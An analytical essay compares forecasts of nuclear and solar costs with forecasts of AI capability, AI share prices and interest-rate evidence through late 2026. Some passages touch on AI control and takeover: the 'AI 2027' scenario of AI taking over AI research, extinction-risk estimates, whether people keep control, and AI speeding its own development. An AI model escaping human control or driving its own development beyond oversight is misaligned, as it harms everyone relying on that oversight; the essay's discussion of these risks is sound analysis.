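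French records gave construction spending by year but not by reactor, so Grubler spread each year's spending over the capacity then under construction. In constant 1998 francs, a kilowatt of capacity cost about 4,200 in 1974, 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. For the last four reactors, the first of wholly French design, it cost about 14,500. Under different assumptions about the timing of spending, the cost still at least tripled. Average construction time doubled, from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last, though running costs stayed flat.

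EDF's forecasters noticed that costs were rising. In 1976 they projected a cost below 6,500 francs for 1985, and two years later they raised that to about 7,800, almost exactly Grubler's estimate of the actual cost. They were wrong about the last four reactors, which they had expected to be cheaper.

*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used figures that the French national auditors published after earlier studies had appeared. It concluded that those studies had overestimated the rise in costs, and that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type, although reactors still became more expensive over the programme as a whole.

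Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) made a broader challenge in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. Earlier studies had covered only 26 per cent of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010, nearly all of them in France and the United States. Their paper uses costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. According to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the paper, costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

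Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) disagreed in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national nuclear utility, without an independent audit. They added that the French auditors had left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, which would also affect Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's results.

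They also object to "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction, as if the plant were built at once. Suppose a reactor costs 100 before interest, and the builder borrows at 8 per cent and spends the money evenly. The debt on opening day is about 122 if construction takes five years and about 151 if it takes ten. Construction times in France lengthened by about that much, so overnight costs understate the increase in total cost.

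The critics have the stronger case on the trend, since costs rose almost everywhere. But the increases varied too much for reactor physics to have determined their size.

### Why costs rose

Grubler suspects that the technology itself is at fault, because reactors are huge, complex and built on site in small numbers, which leaves little chance to learn by repetition. He mainly blames design changes in France, where EDF wanted bigger reactors, manufacturers wanted more French components, and the state research agency wanted its own design. Planners also overestimated demand. In 1973 they expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used about 430. When EDF realized it was building too much, it stretched out the remaining work to keep its skilled teams together, which added to the cost.

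Lovering and her co-authors put more weight on institutions. South Korea began with proven imported designs, and one utility has designed, built and run all its reactors. The United States had many utilities, and a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought stricter rules. American reactors under construction at the time cost up to nearly $11,000 a kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to AEI, a think tank. Yet the St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida took only six years to build and cost $3,100 a kilowatt, the Breakthrough Institute reports. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs, but note that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before it.

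Eash-Gates and colleagues used cost records to study why American nuclear plants became more expensive to build. Among 107 plants, costs slightly more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. Costs could still have fallen within each design, so they examined the four most common designs separately. In three of them the first plant was the cheapest, and in the fourth it was among the cheapest. They then split the costs of one standard design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, on-site supervision and temporary buildings. A government database they cite lists some likely reasons, including new safety rules, design changes during construction, and work that crews had to redo.

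Most of the error in forecasts of nuclear power's cost therefore came from the difficulty of managing construction while regulations changed. Nuclear engineers were right that fission would produce electricity, but physical laws did not determine how much it would cost.

### How a learning curve works

Solar panels followed a learning curve, in which unit cost depends on how many units the industry has ever made:

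cost = *c*₀ × (*x*/*x*₀)^(−*a*)

Here *x* is total production to date, *c*₀ is the cost when that total was *x*₀, and *a* sets how fast costs fall. If each doubling of *x* cuts the cost by 20 per cent, then 2^(−*a*) = 0.8 and *a* is about 0.32. After ten doublings, total production has grown about a thousandfold and the cost has fallen by 89 per cent, to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, of its starting level.

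The time ten doublings take depends on how fast the industry grows. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar output grew by an average of 44 per cent a year for thirty years, doubling roughly every 1.9 years. At that rate, a saving of 20 per cent per doubling would lower costs by about 11 per cent a year. Farmer and Lafond found that solar module prices had in fact fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. If growth slowed to 7 per cent a year, costs would fall along the same curve by only about 2 per cent a year.

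American reactors became more expensive as more were built. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that each doubling of the total built multiplied the cost by 2.15, so three doublings would multiply it by about ten.

The engineer Theodore Wright proposed the learning curve in 1936, for aircraft. The main alternative is a general form of Moore's law, originally a prediction about computer chips, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year however much anyone produces. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The typical error grew roughly like this:

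√|log₁₀(actual cost/forecast cost)| ≈ 0.17 + 0.025 × years ahead

By that formula, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty.

Farmer and Lafond worked out how large an error to expect for any single technology. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the average squared error, measured in units of the technology's yearly volatility, is

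(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* in the brackets comes from accumulated shocks, and *τ*²/*m* comes from error in estimating the trend. The squared errors in their data were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years. After they added a correction, the model matched the errors of more than 6,000 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. This match is slightly weaker evidence for the model because they chose the size of the correction to fit those errors.

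For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used a trend of −10 per cent a year and a volatility of 15 per cent. These figures give a central forecast for 2030 of about $0.15 a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 per cent range from about $0.02 to $1.20. The size of the fall is therefore very uncertain, but they put the chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at only about 5 per cent.

These tests don't show that most hopeful forecasts about new technologies come true, because they cover only technologies that reliably improved. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14 per cent a year in their data. Way and colleagues say that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. A forecaster can therefore use the method to judge how far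 to trust an existing trend, but in 1958 neither nuclear nor solar power had one. The tests leave out the failures, whereas historians tend to study only the booms that crashed.

### Official projections of solar costs

By 2010 solar power did have a long trend of falling costs, but most official projections did not account for it. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, from nine teams that model energy and the economy for climate policy. The ten-year figures in the table are calculated from the yearly rates.

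| | Fall per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| All projections | under 6% | under 46% |
| Actual | 15% | 80% |

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, also projected solar costs well above the actual ones, even in the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation. The modellers call these figures projections, not forecasts, but governments use them to plan. Many of the models included Wright's law, but they also included minimum costs for solar power and limits on how fast it could spread. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these minimums.

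According to Way and colleagues, a forecast of 2020 solar costs published in 2010, which used a simple learning curve called Wright's law, was far more accurate than any projection from the models or the agency at that time. They also tested their own version of the law on past data, and most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within its 95 per cent range. That test was easier than real forecasting, because they gave the formula the production figures for the years it was predicting.

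Expert surveys had the same bias as the official projections. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts from surveys and from formulas against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Both underestimated progress in almost every case, but the formulas came closer.

Trends in how fast a technology spreads are less reliable. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. They compared this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency in which solar panels supply 16 per cent of electricity in 2050. The energy think tank Ember put solar's share of electricity at about 7 per cent in 2024, and its share of all energy is smaller. The extrapolation will therefore prove far too high, while the agency's figure looks too low.

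### How belief made solar power cheaper

The prediction that solar panels would become cheap was partly self-fulfilling. In 2000, Germany passed a law that guaranteed owners of solar panels a high fixed price for their electricity for twenty years. Such a subsidy makes little sense unless its supporters expect panels to become cheap enough to sell without it. The guarantee created customers, and manufacturers, increasingly in China, built larger factories to supply them. These factories made cheaper panels, which persuaded other governments that solar power was worth supporting.

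This is positive feedback, as in Soros's account of bubbles, but it produced knowledge that lasts after enthusiasm fades, such as how to cut thinner silicon wafers. The evidence that mortgages were safe, by contrast, disappeared when house prices stopped rising. Investors in solar manufacturers could still lose everything. Suntech, which had been the world's largest panel maker, defaulted on its bonds in 2013, and panels kept getting cheaper afterward.

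It's hard to say how much belief contributed to the fall in cost. If Wright's law describes the cause, nearly all of the fall depended on somebody building factories, whereas if Moore's law does, panels would have become cheap on roughly the same schedule without the subsidies. The two are barely distinguishable in the data. The economist Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that if costs fall at a steady rate *m* and total production grows at a steady rate *g*, cost will follow Wright's law with *a* = *m*/*g*, whatever is causing the fall. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown at a roughly steady rate in almost all their 62 technologies. Lower costs also raise production, because cheaper panels sell better. Still, mass production needs a mass market, and satellites and remote cabins would never have provided one. Subsidies and the expectations behind them probably account for a large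 part of the fall since 2000.

Nuclear power had the same kind of support. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced that it would order about 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years, and for a decade belief in nuclear power led to new reactors as reliably as belief in solar power later led to new panels. Such belief can increase production, but it can't ensure that production lowers costs. Solar panels became cheaper as more were made, but reactors did not. Koomey and colleagues attribute this difference partly to panels being mass-manufactured and reactors being built on site. A factory makes millions of nearly identical panels, while France built 58 reactors in several designs.

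Building reactors may even have raised their cost. Grubler describes a hypothesis from earlier writers that as a complex technology spreads, people discover more problems with it and it becomes more complicated to build. If so, a forecast of cheap nuclear power would partly defeat itself by encouraging people to build reactors. But reactors also became more expensive as time passed and rules changed, so this effect may explain little of the link between the number built and the cost. Either way, the reply to the AI sceptics is wrong that physical technology has no feedback at all, though such technology does lack a crowd of traders who profit by making a true forecast useless.

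### The record of technology forecasts

Two technologies are too few to estimate a failure rate, but researchers have scored longer lists of forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) reported that judges rated fewer than half of the forecasts as both good and timely, though about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications met that standard. Kahn and Wiener were therefore badly overconfident, and no market had affected their forecasts.

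Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) had experts assess forecasts from the 1990s about military technology around 2020. The forecasts averaged 0.76 on a scale where 1 is fully accurate, and those about gathering and processing information were more accurate than those about physical effects such as weapons. Carie Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) drew on a wider range of published forecasts, so it depends less on the judgement of one or two authors. But anyone assembling such a collection has to decide which statements are precise enough to score, and vague predictions are probably the most likely to be left out.

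These figures aren't directly comparable with the record in finance, where about half of the American industries whose shares had doubled in two years then crashed. That rate describes what happened to prices after a boom, whether or not anybody had made a forecast. The technology studies scored forecasts, many of which extended existing trends and so weren't novelty claims. An average accuracy of 0.76 also isn't a success rate, because it could mean that 76 forecasts in 100 were perfect and the rest worthless, or that every forecast was about three-quarters right. The measures also treat timing differently. A videophone that arrives ten years late counts against the forecaster, while a share-price boom that lasts beyond two years before crashing counts as a success.

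Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the same judges scored all the forecasts by the same rules. In both Albright's and Kott and Perconti's results, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about any other field. Market feedback doesn't explain that gap, since traders could no more undermine a forecast about aircraft than one about computers. A more likely reason is that the cost of computing fell quickly and unusually steadily, like that of solar panels but unlike that of reactors. Farmer and Lafond found that transistors became about 40 per cent cheaper every year, so a forecaster who was wrong by a factor of two about how many transistors a machine would need was wrong by less than two years about when people could afford it.

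## AI forecasts and AI share prices, 2022 to 2026

AI is an information technology, so judging by past technology forecasts, predictions about it might do fairly well. But people make three kinds of claim about AI, and one kind can come true while another fails, as happened with the internet. Capability claims are about what AI systems will be able to do. Asset claims are about what investments are worth, such as shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Social claims are about AI's effects on society, from faster economic growth to human extinction.

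### How forecasters did on capability

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and related technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers. Four of these were about AI's results in tests and competitions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

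| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters especially. But the four misses aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated the improvement in language models would have been wrong on all four.

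The same people were too hopeful about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters underestimated progress in software and overestimated it in chemical plants, and trading caused neither error.

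Across all the questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule is close to what sceptics of novelty claims recommend. It did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that didn't happen, but it would have failed badly on the AI tests.

More recent forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his own and several groups' predictions against 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

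Forecasters did even worse on original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at only 7 per cent.

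Todd blames his early errors partly on treating progress as a straight line. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in six months. A forecaster who adds two points every six months expects 8 per cent after another year, but if the score keeps doubling it will reach 16. He also thought a recent acceleration might fade, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Some forecasters were too optimistic. Todd found that what AI company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over AI research and quickly becoming superhuman. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent, which means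 that a year of predicted progress takes 16 months.

Optimistic AI forecasts would look less accurate over a longer period. The economist Herbert Simon, for example, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. But since 2022 the usual error about AI capability has been to expect too little, whereas new-era claims in finance are typically too optimistic.

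### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to questions asked in April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

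The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047, three years earlier than the experts', although they had been the more sceptical group about AI in 2022.

The panel's near-term forecasts looked slow before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how many hours a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Reaching eight hours from there would take less than one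 and a half doublings, but the median expert gave only a 50 per cent chance of reaching it by 2030.

Members of the AI Futures Project expect much faster progress. In April its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

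Their main new evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the forecast, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It combined many test results into a single score and found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current extra speed. That gives an AI-driven speed of

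1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times the old pace. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's models had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November.

This relies heavily on one company. METR's statistical range for the 1.9 figure was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be barely noticeable. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the evidence. Lifland and colleagues also extended several other trends. Most pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but some rely on companies' own reports of how much AI helps.

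The panel and the AI Futures Project asked different questions at different times, but that can't explain a gap of about twenty years between their forecasts. Forecasters like those on the panel have usually underestimated the pace of progress, while *AI 2027* has so far overestimated it. The actual pace may well fall between the two forecasts, but both track records are too short to show where.

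### Share prices in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October 2026. On 5 November, the day METR published its report on Anthropic, the index fell 5.5 per cent. An index of chip shares fell 12 per cent that day and Nvidia fell 9 per cent, according to *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, calculated that the chip index lost 25 per cent over October and November. By then it was 35.5 per cent below its June record, close to the 40 per cent fall that Greenwood and colleagues counted as a crash, but still 33 per cent higher than at the start of the year. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, reported that the index fell another 6.4 per cent on 4 December and the Nasdaq closed 2.4 per cent lower at 24,187.

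Investors had little reason in those weeks to think that AI had stopped improving. The sell-off on 5 November followed Democratic victories in the American midterm elections, which investors feared would slow data-centre construction. Interest rates had also risen since late summer, making it harder for smaller AI companies to borrow. One fund manager told Reuters that the market was "moving from the promise of AI to the price of AI", but added that AI would still transform the world in the long run.

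A business can beat outside forecasts and still disappoint investors. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put OpenAI's annual rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20 per cent below an internal target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Investors who had paid for that growth were disappointed by results that most outside forecasters would have thought excellent two years earlier.

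Share prices and AI capability aren't completely separate, since Xinhua linked the shortfall to a muted response to OpenAI's latest model. Other news also moved shares on 4 December, including a weak jobs report and an expected delay to Nvidia's quarterly filing. Still, as in the dot-com crash, share prices could fall while the technology improved rapidly, so the autumn's losses don't show that forecasts of AI capability failed.

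### Forecasts of AI's effects on society

Forecasts of extinction are much harder to check. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while experts put it at 3 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on short-run questions and how likely they thought extinction was. That superforecasters did worse at predicting AI test results is therefore little reason to prefer the experts' figure. The risk of extinction depends on how fast AI improves, whether people can control the systems, and whether they stop using them if they can't. Superforecasters who thought the risk was low because powerful AI was far off have reason to raise their estimate. An AI system winning an olympiad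 medal gives little reason to do the same to those who thought people would keep control.

To rate less extreme effects, the institute's panel used the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology as important as electricity, level 9 is one comparable to agriculture, and level 10 is one comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24 per cent for level 9 and 11 per cent for level 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose in about nine months from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts.

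AI has not yet made much difference to the economy as a whole. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI has therefore exceeded forecasts of its capabilities but not of its economic effects. Those effects may take longer to appear, as they did with the internet, or AI systems may be less useful at work than their test results suggest.

### What interest rates would show

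Investors have money at stake on AI's long-run effects, and an argument by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish is that interest rates reveal what they expect. The argument relies on a standard formula:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (after inflation), *ρ* measures impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is economic growth, and *γ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to being poor now and rich later. Chow and colleagues include extinction risk in *ρ*, but separating it makes the argument easier to follow.

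People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon. They then lend less, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate. Real interest rates should therefore rise if people expect AI to greatly speed up growth or think it might kill everyone.

Suppose impatience is 1 per cent, *γ* is 1 and there is no extinction risk. With growth of 2 per cent, the real interest rate is 3 per cent. With growth of 30 per cent, a common threshold for "explosive" growth due to AI, it is 31 per cent. If growth stays at 2 per cent but the annual risk of human extinction is 10 per cent, the rate is 13 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it, because real rates in their data had never exceeded 5 per cent and the American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 per cent.

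Those examples assume that everyone is certain about the future. Suppose instead that investors see a 20 per cent chance that growth will jump to 30 per cent in ten years, and otherwise expect 2 per cent for ever. A bond that pays $1 in thirty years is worth about 41 cents if growth stays at 2 per cent. If growth did jump, people would be so rich that an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them. Investors would therefore pay about 20 per cent less for the bond, or 33 cents, and its yearly return would rise from 3 to 3.7 per cent. A 20 per cent chance of extinction within thirty years would also raise the return by only 0.7 percentage points.

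By the same calculation, interest rates can't settle the disagreement in the 2022 tournament. A 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 0.04 per cent a year and would add 0.04 percentage points to interest rates. The superforecasters' estimate would add about 0.005. Ordinary economic news regularly moves bond yields by more than either amount. Bonds are a better test of the belief that explosive growth is likely soon, since a 50 per cent chance of it would raise the 30-year rate in this example to 5.3 per cent.

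By 4 December 2026, the yield on 10-year Treasury bonds was 5.02 per cent, but that figure includes expected inflation. If investors expected inflation of 2 per cent, the real rate would be about 3 per cent, which is consistent with ordinary growth under the formula. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise rates the following week, so the high yields may have nothing to do with AI.

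The evidence for the formula is mixed. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. But the data cover only a few decades of overlapping periods, and growth in the four countries tends to move together. Their evidence on how the risk of death affects saving comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings fit the theory, but nobody has observed how a whole bond market reacts to a risk of extinction.

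Investors could also be wrong. Chow and colleagues estimated that, if so, traders were missing at least $1 trillion in profits on American government bonds alone. Someone who expected real rates to rise could bet against long-term bonds, but would lose money for as long as other investors disagreed. If AI then killed everyone, the investor would not live to spend any profit. Chow and colleagues suggest that people who expect this could instead borrow cheaply and spend the money now.

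Share prices are a worse guide to the same beliefs, because higher interest rates make future dividends less valuable. If *γ* is 2, an extra percentage point of growth adds two points to the return investors require but only one to the growth of dividends, so the share-price formula used earlier for internet shares gives a lower price. Share prices could therefore fall even as investors become more confident that AI will speed up growth.

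### Why bond yields fell after model releases

The formula implies that bond yields should rise when a new AI model is released if the model makes investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. It finds that yields on long-term government bonds fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

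They compared the releases with randomly chosen dates in the same years to check that the fall in yields wasn't chance, and it was statistically significant at many maturities. They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts. A release counted as good news about AI progress if the site's median date for general AI moved earlier around that time, and as bad news if it moved later. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount only around the good-news releases.

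Taken at face value, the formula would mean that good news about AI makes investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplified model, with *γ* at 2, the average fall corresponds to a drop of either 0.049 percentage points in expected growth or 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. The second number is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by two. The extreme outcome could be extinction or a world so rich that money stops mattering, since a bond is worthless to its owner in both.

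Other explanations don't require investors to lower their expectations for growth. AI's gains may go mainly to owners of shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to be poorer. Or wealthy households may receive most of the gains and save much of them, which would increase demand for safe assets.

Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that AI makes American government debt safer because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, once fully priced in, lower yields by about 0.7 points. In an earlier sample of 17 releases, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days, which by their estimate would require only about 0.01 points of extra annual growth. But the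 argument depends on Congress not using the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

These explanations don't directly account for the difference between good and bad news. If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but it didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the releases they classified as bad were still mildly good news by other measures of AI progress.

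The pattern may also depend on which models researchers include. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 models, 23 of them open, meaning that anyone could download and modify them. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones. The effect across all the releases was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between releases where Metaculus forecasts had moved earlier and those where they had moved later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main evidence that investors were reacting to AI progress.

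Björkegren also points out that, on the original study's estimates, releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by a surprising total of 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25 per cent. If changing beliefs about extreme outcomes were the cause, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of one would have fallen by 3 percentage points. They would have had to start out believing that humanity had at least a 3 per cent chance each year of extinction or limitless wealth.

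Investors may well react to new AI models, but bond yields don't clearly show what they have concluded. This also weakens Chow and colleagues' argument. If good news about AI can lower yields through government finances or the distribution of wealth, yields can be low even when investors take fast AI progress seriously.

### How beliefs affect AI development

Bond and share prices also affect AI development, because companies need investors' money to buy computing power. When investors expect AI to be profitable, they buy shares and lend at low interest rates, and companies build data centres. The added computing power helps produce better systems, which attract more investment. Solar power benefited from similar feedback, and in both cases part of what the investment produces can remain after investors lose their enthusiasm.

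The same process can run in reverse. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, fell by half or more in the month after the Nasdaq's October record. On 5 November, the cost of insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record of about $12.70 a year, which suggested that lenders would want very high interest to fund more data centres. Analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity the United States is expected to add in 2028. A forecaster who correctly judged in September how much AI would improve with a given amount of computing power could still be wrong about 2028, because investors might not fund that much computing power and voters might not allow it.

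It is unclear how much a fall in share prices would slow AI. If METR is right that growth in computing power doesn't explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, progress depends heavily on better methods, which would still be available after a fall. But researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a long shortage of money would probably slow progress in both.

If AI speeds up AI research, it creates another kind of feedback, in which better systems help to produce still better ones whatever anyone believes. METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up is the best available estimate of this effect, though METR describes it as very uncertain. Unlike a share-price boom, which ends when buyers lose faith, this process would end only when researchers ran short of computing power or ideas, or when somebody decided to stop it.

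The AI Futures Project hopes people will believe its forecast and act in time to make 2027 the wrong date. In August 2026 it published proposals for American regulations to slow the most advanced AI development, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. In its November forecast, the group called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because its members think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe.

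## How far the financial record applies to AI forecasts

Many financial new-era claims turn out wrong because people act on them, and the AI Futures Project hopes people will make its own forecast wrong in the same way. A sceptic therefore can't simply apply the failure rate of those claims to forecasts about machines. The sceptic would first have to exclude the claims that failed, or came true, because people acted on them.

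### An adjusted base rate

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose someone collects 100 new-era claims and finds that 15 held and 85 failed. In 20 of the failures, feedback was the only cause, so the claim would have held if nobody had traded or lent money because of it. Five of the successes were self-fulfilling and would have failed if nobody had believed them. The raw success rate is 15 per cent. In a field without feedback, the 20 failures become successes and the 5 successes become failures:

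(15 + 20 − 5)/100 = 30%

Removing feedback doubles the success rate, but 70 claims in 100 still fail. In this example, feedback alone caused 20 of the 85 failures, or about 24 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with that share and with the number of claims that held before feedback was removed. It assumes five self-fulfilling successes in every case.

| Share of failures due to feedback alone | Adjusted success rate if 15 of 100 held | Adjusted success rate if 50 of 100 held |
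|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 45% |
| 20% | 27% | 55% |
| 40% | 44% | 65% |
| 60% | 61% | 75% |
| 80% | 78% | 85% |

With a starting rate of 15 per cent, a claim is as likely to hold as to fail only if feedback alone caused at least 40 of the 85 failures, or 47 per cent. The right-hand column starts from one half, roughly the rate for American industries whose shares had doubled in two years. Changing which claims belong in the collection can therefore affect the answer more than changing the estimated effect of feedback by 20 points.

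Feedback probably caused 40 to 75 per cent of the decline in returns on published trading rules, but the left-hand column needs the share of failed claims that failed only because of feedback. The average rule in McLean and Pontiff's study earned 0.58 per cent a month at first. Removing their estimate for luck leaves 0.43, and traders then cut it to 0.24. A claim that the rule would keep earning 0.5 per cent would have failed even if nobody had traded on it, while a claim of 0.3 per cent failed only because people did. Nobody has counted the failures caused only by feedback across finance. A share of 20 to 40 per cent seems plausible for a mixed collection of claims, and at that level most claims that start from 15 per cent still fail.

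AI forecasters might also object to subtracting the self-fulfilling successes, since belief in AI helps fund its development. Counting those successes raises the figure from 30 to 35 per cent.

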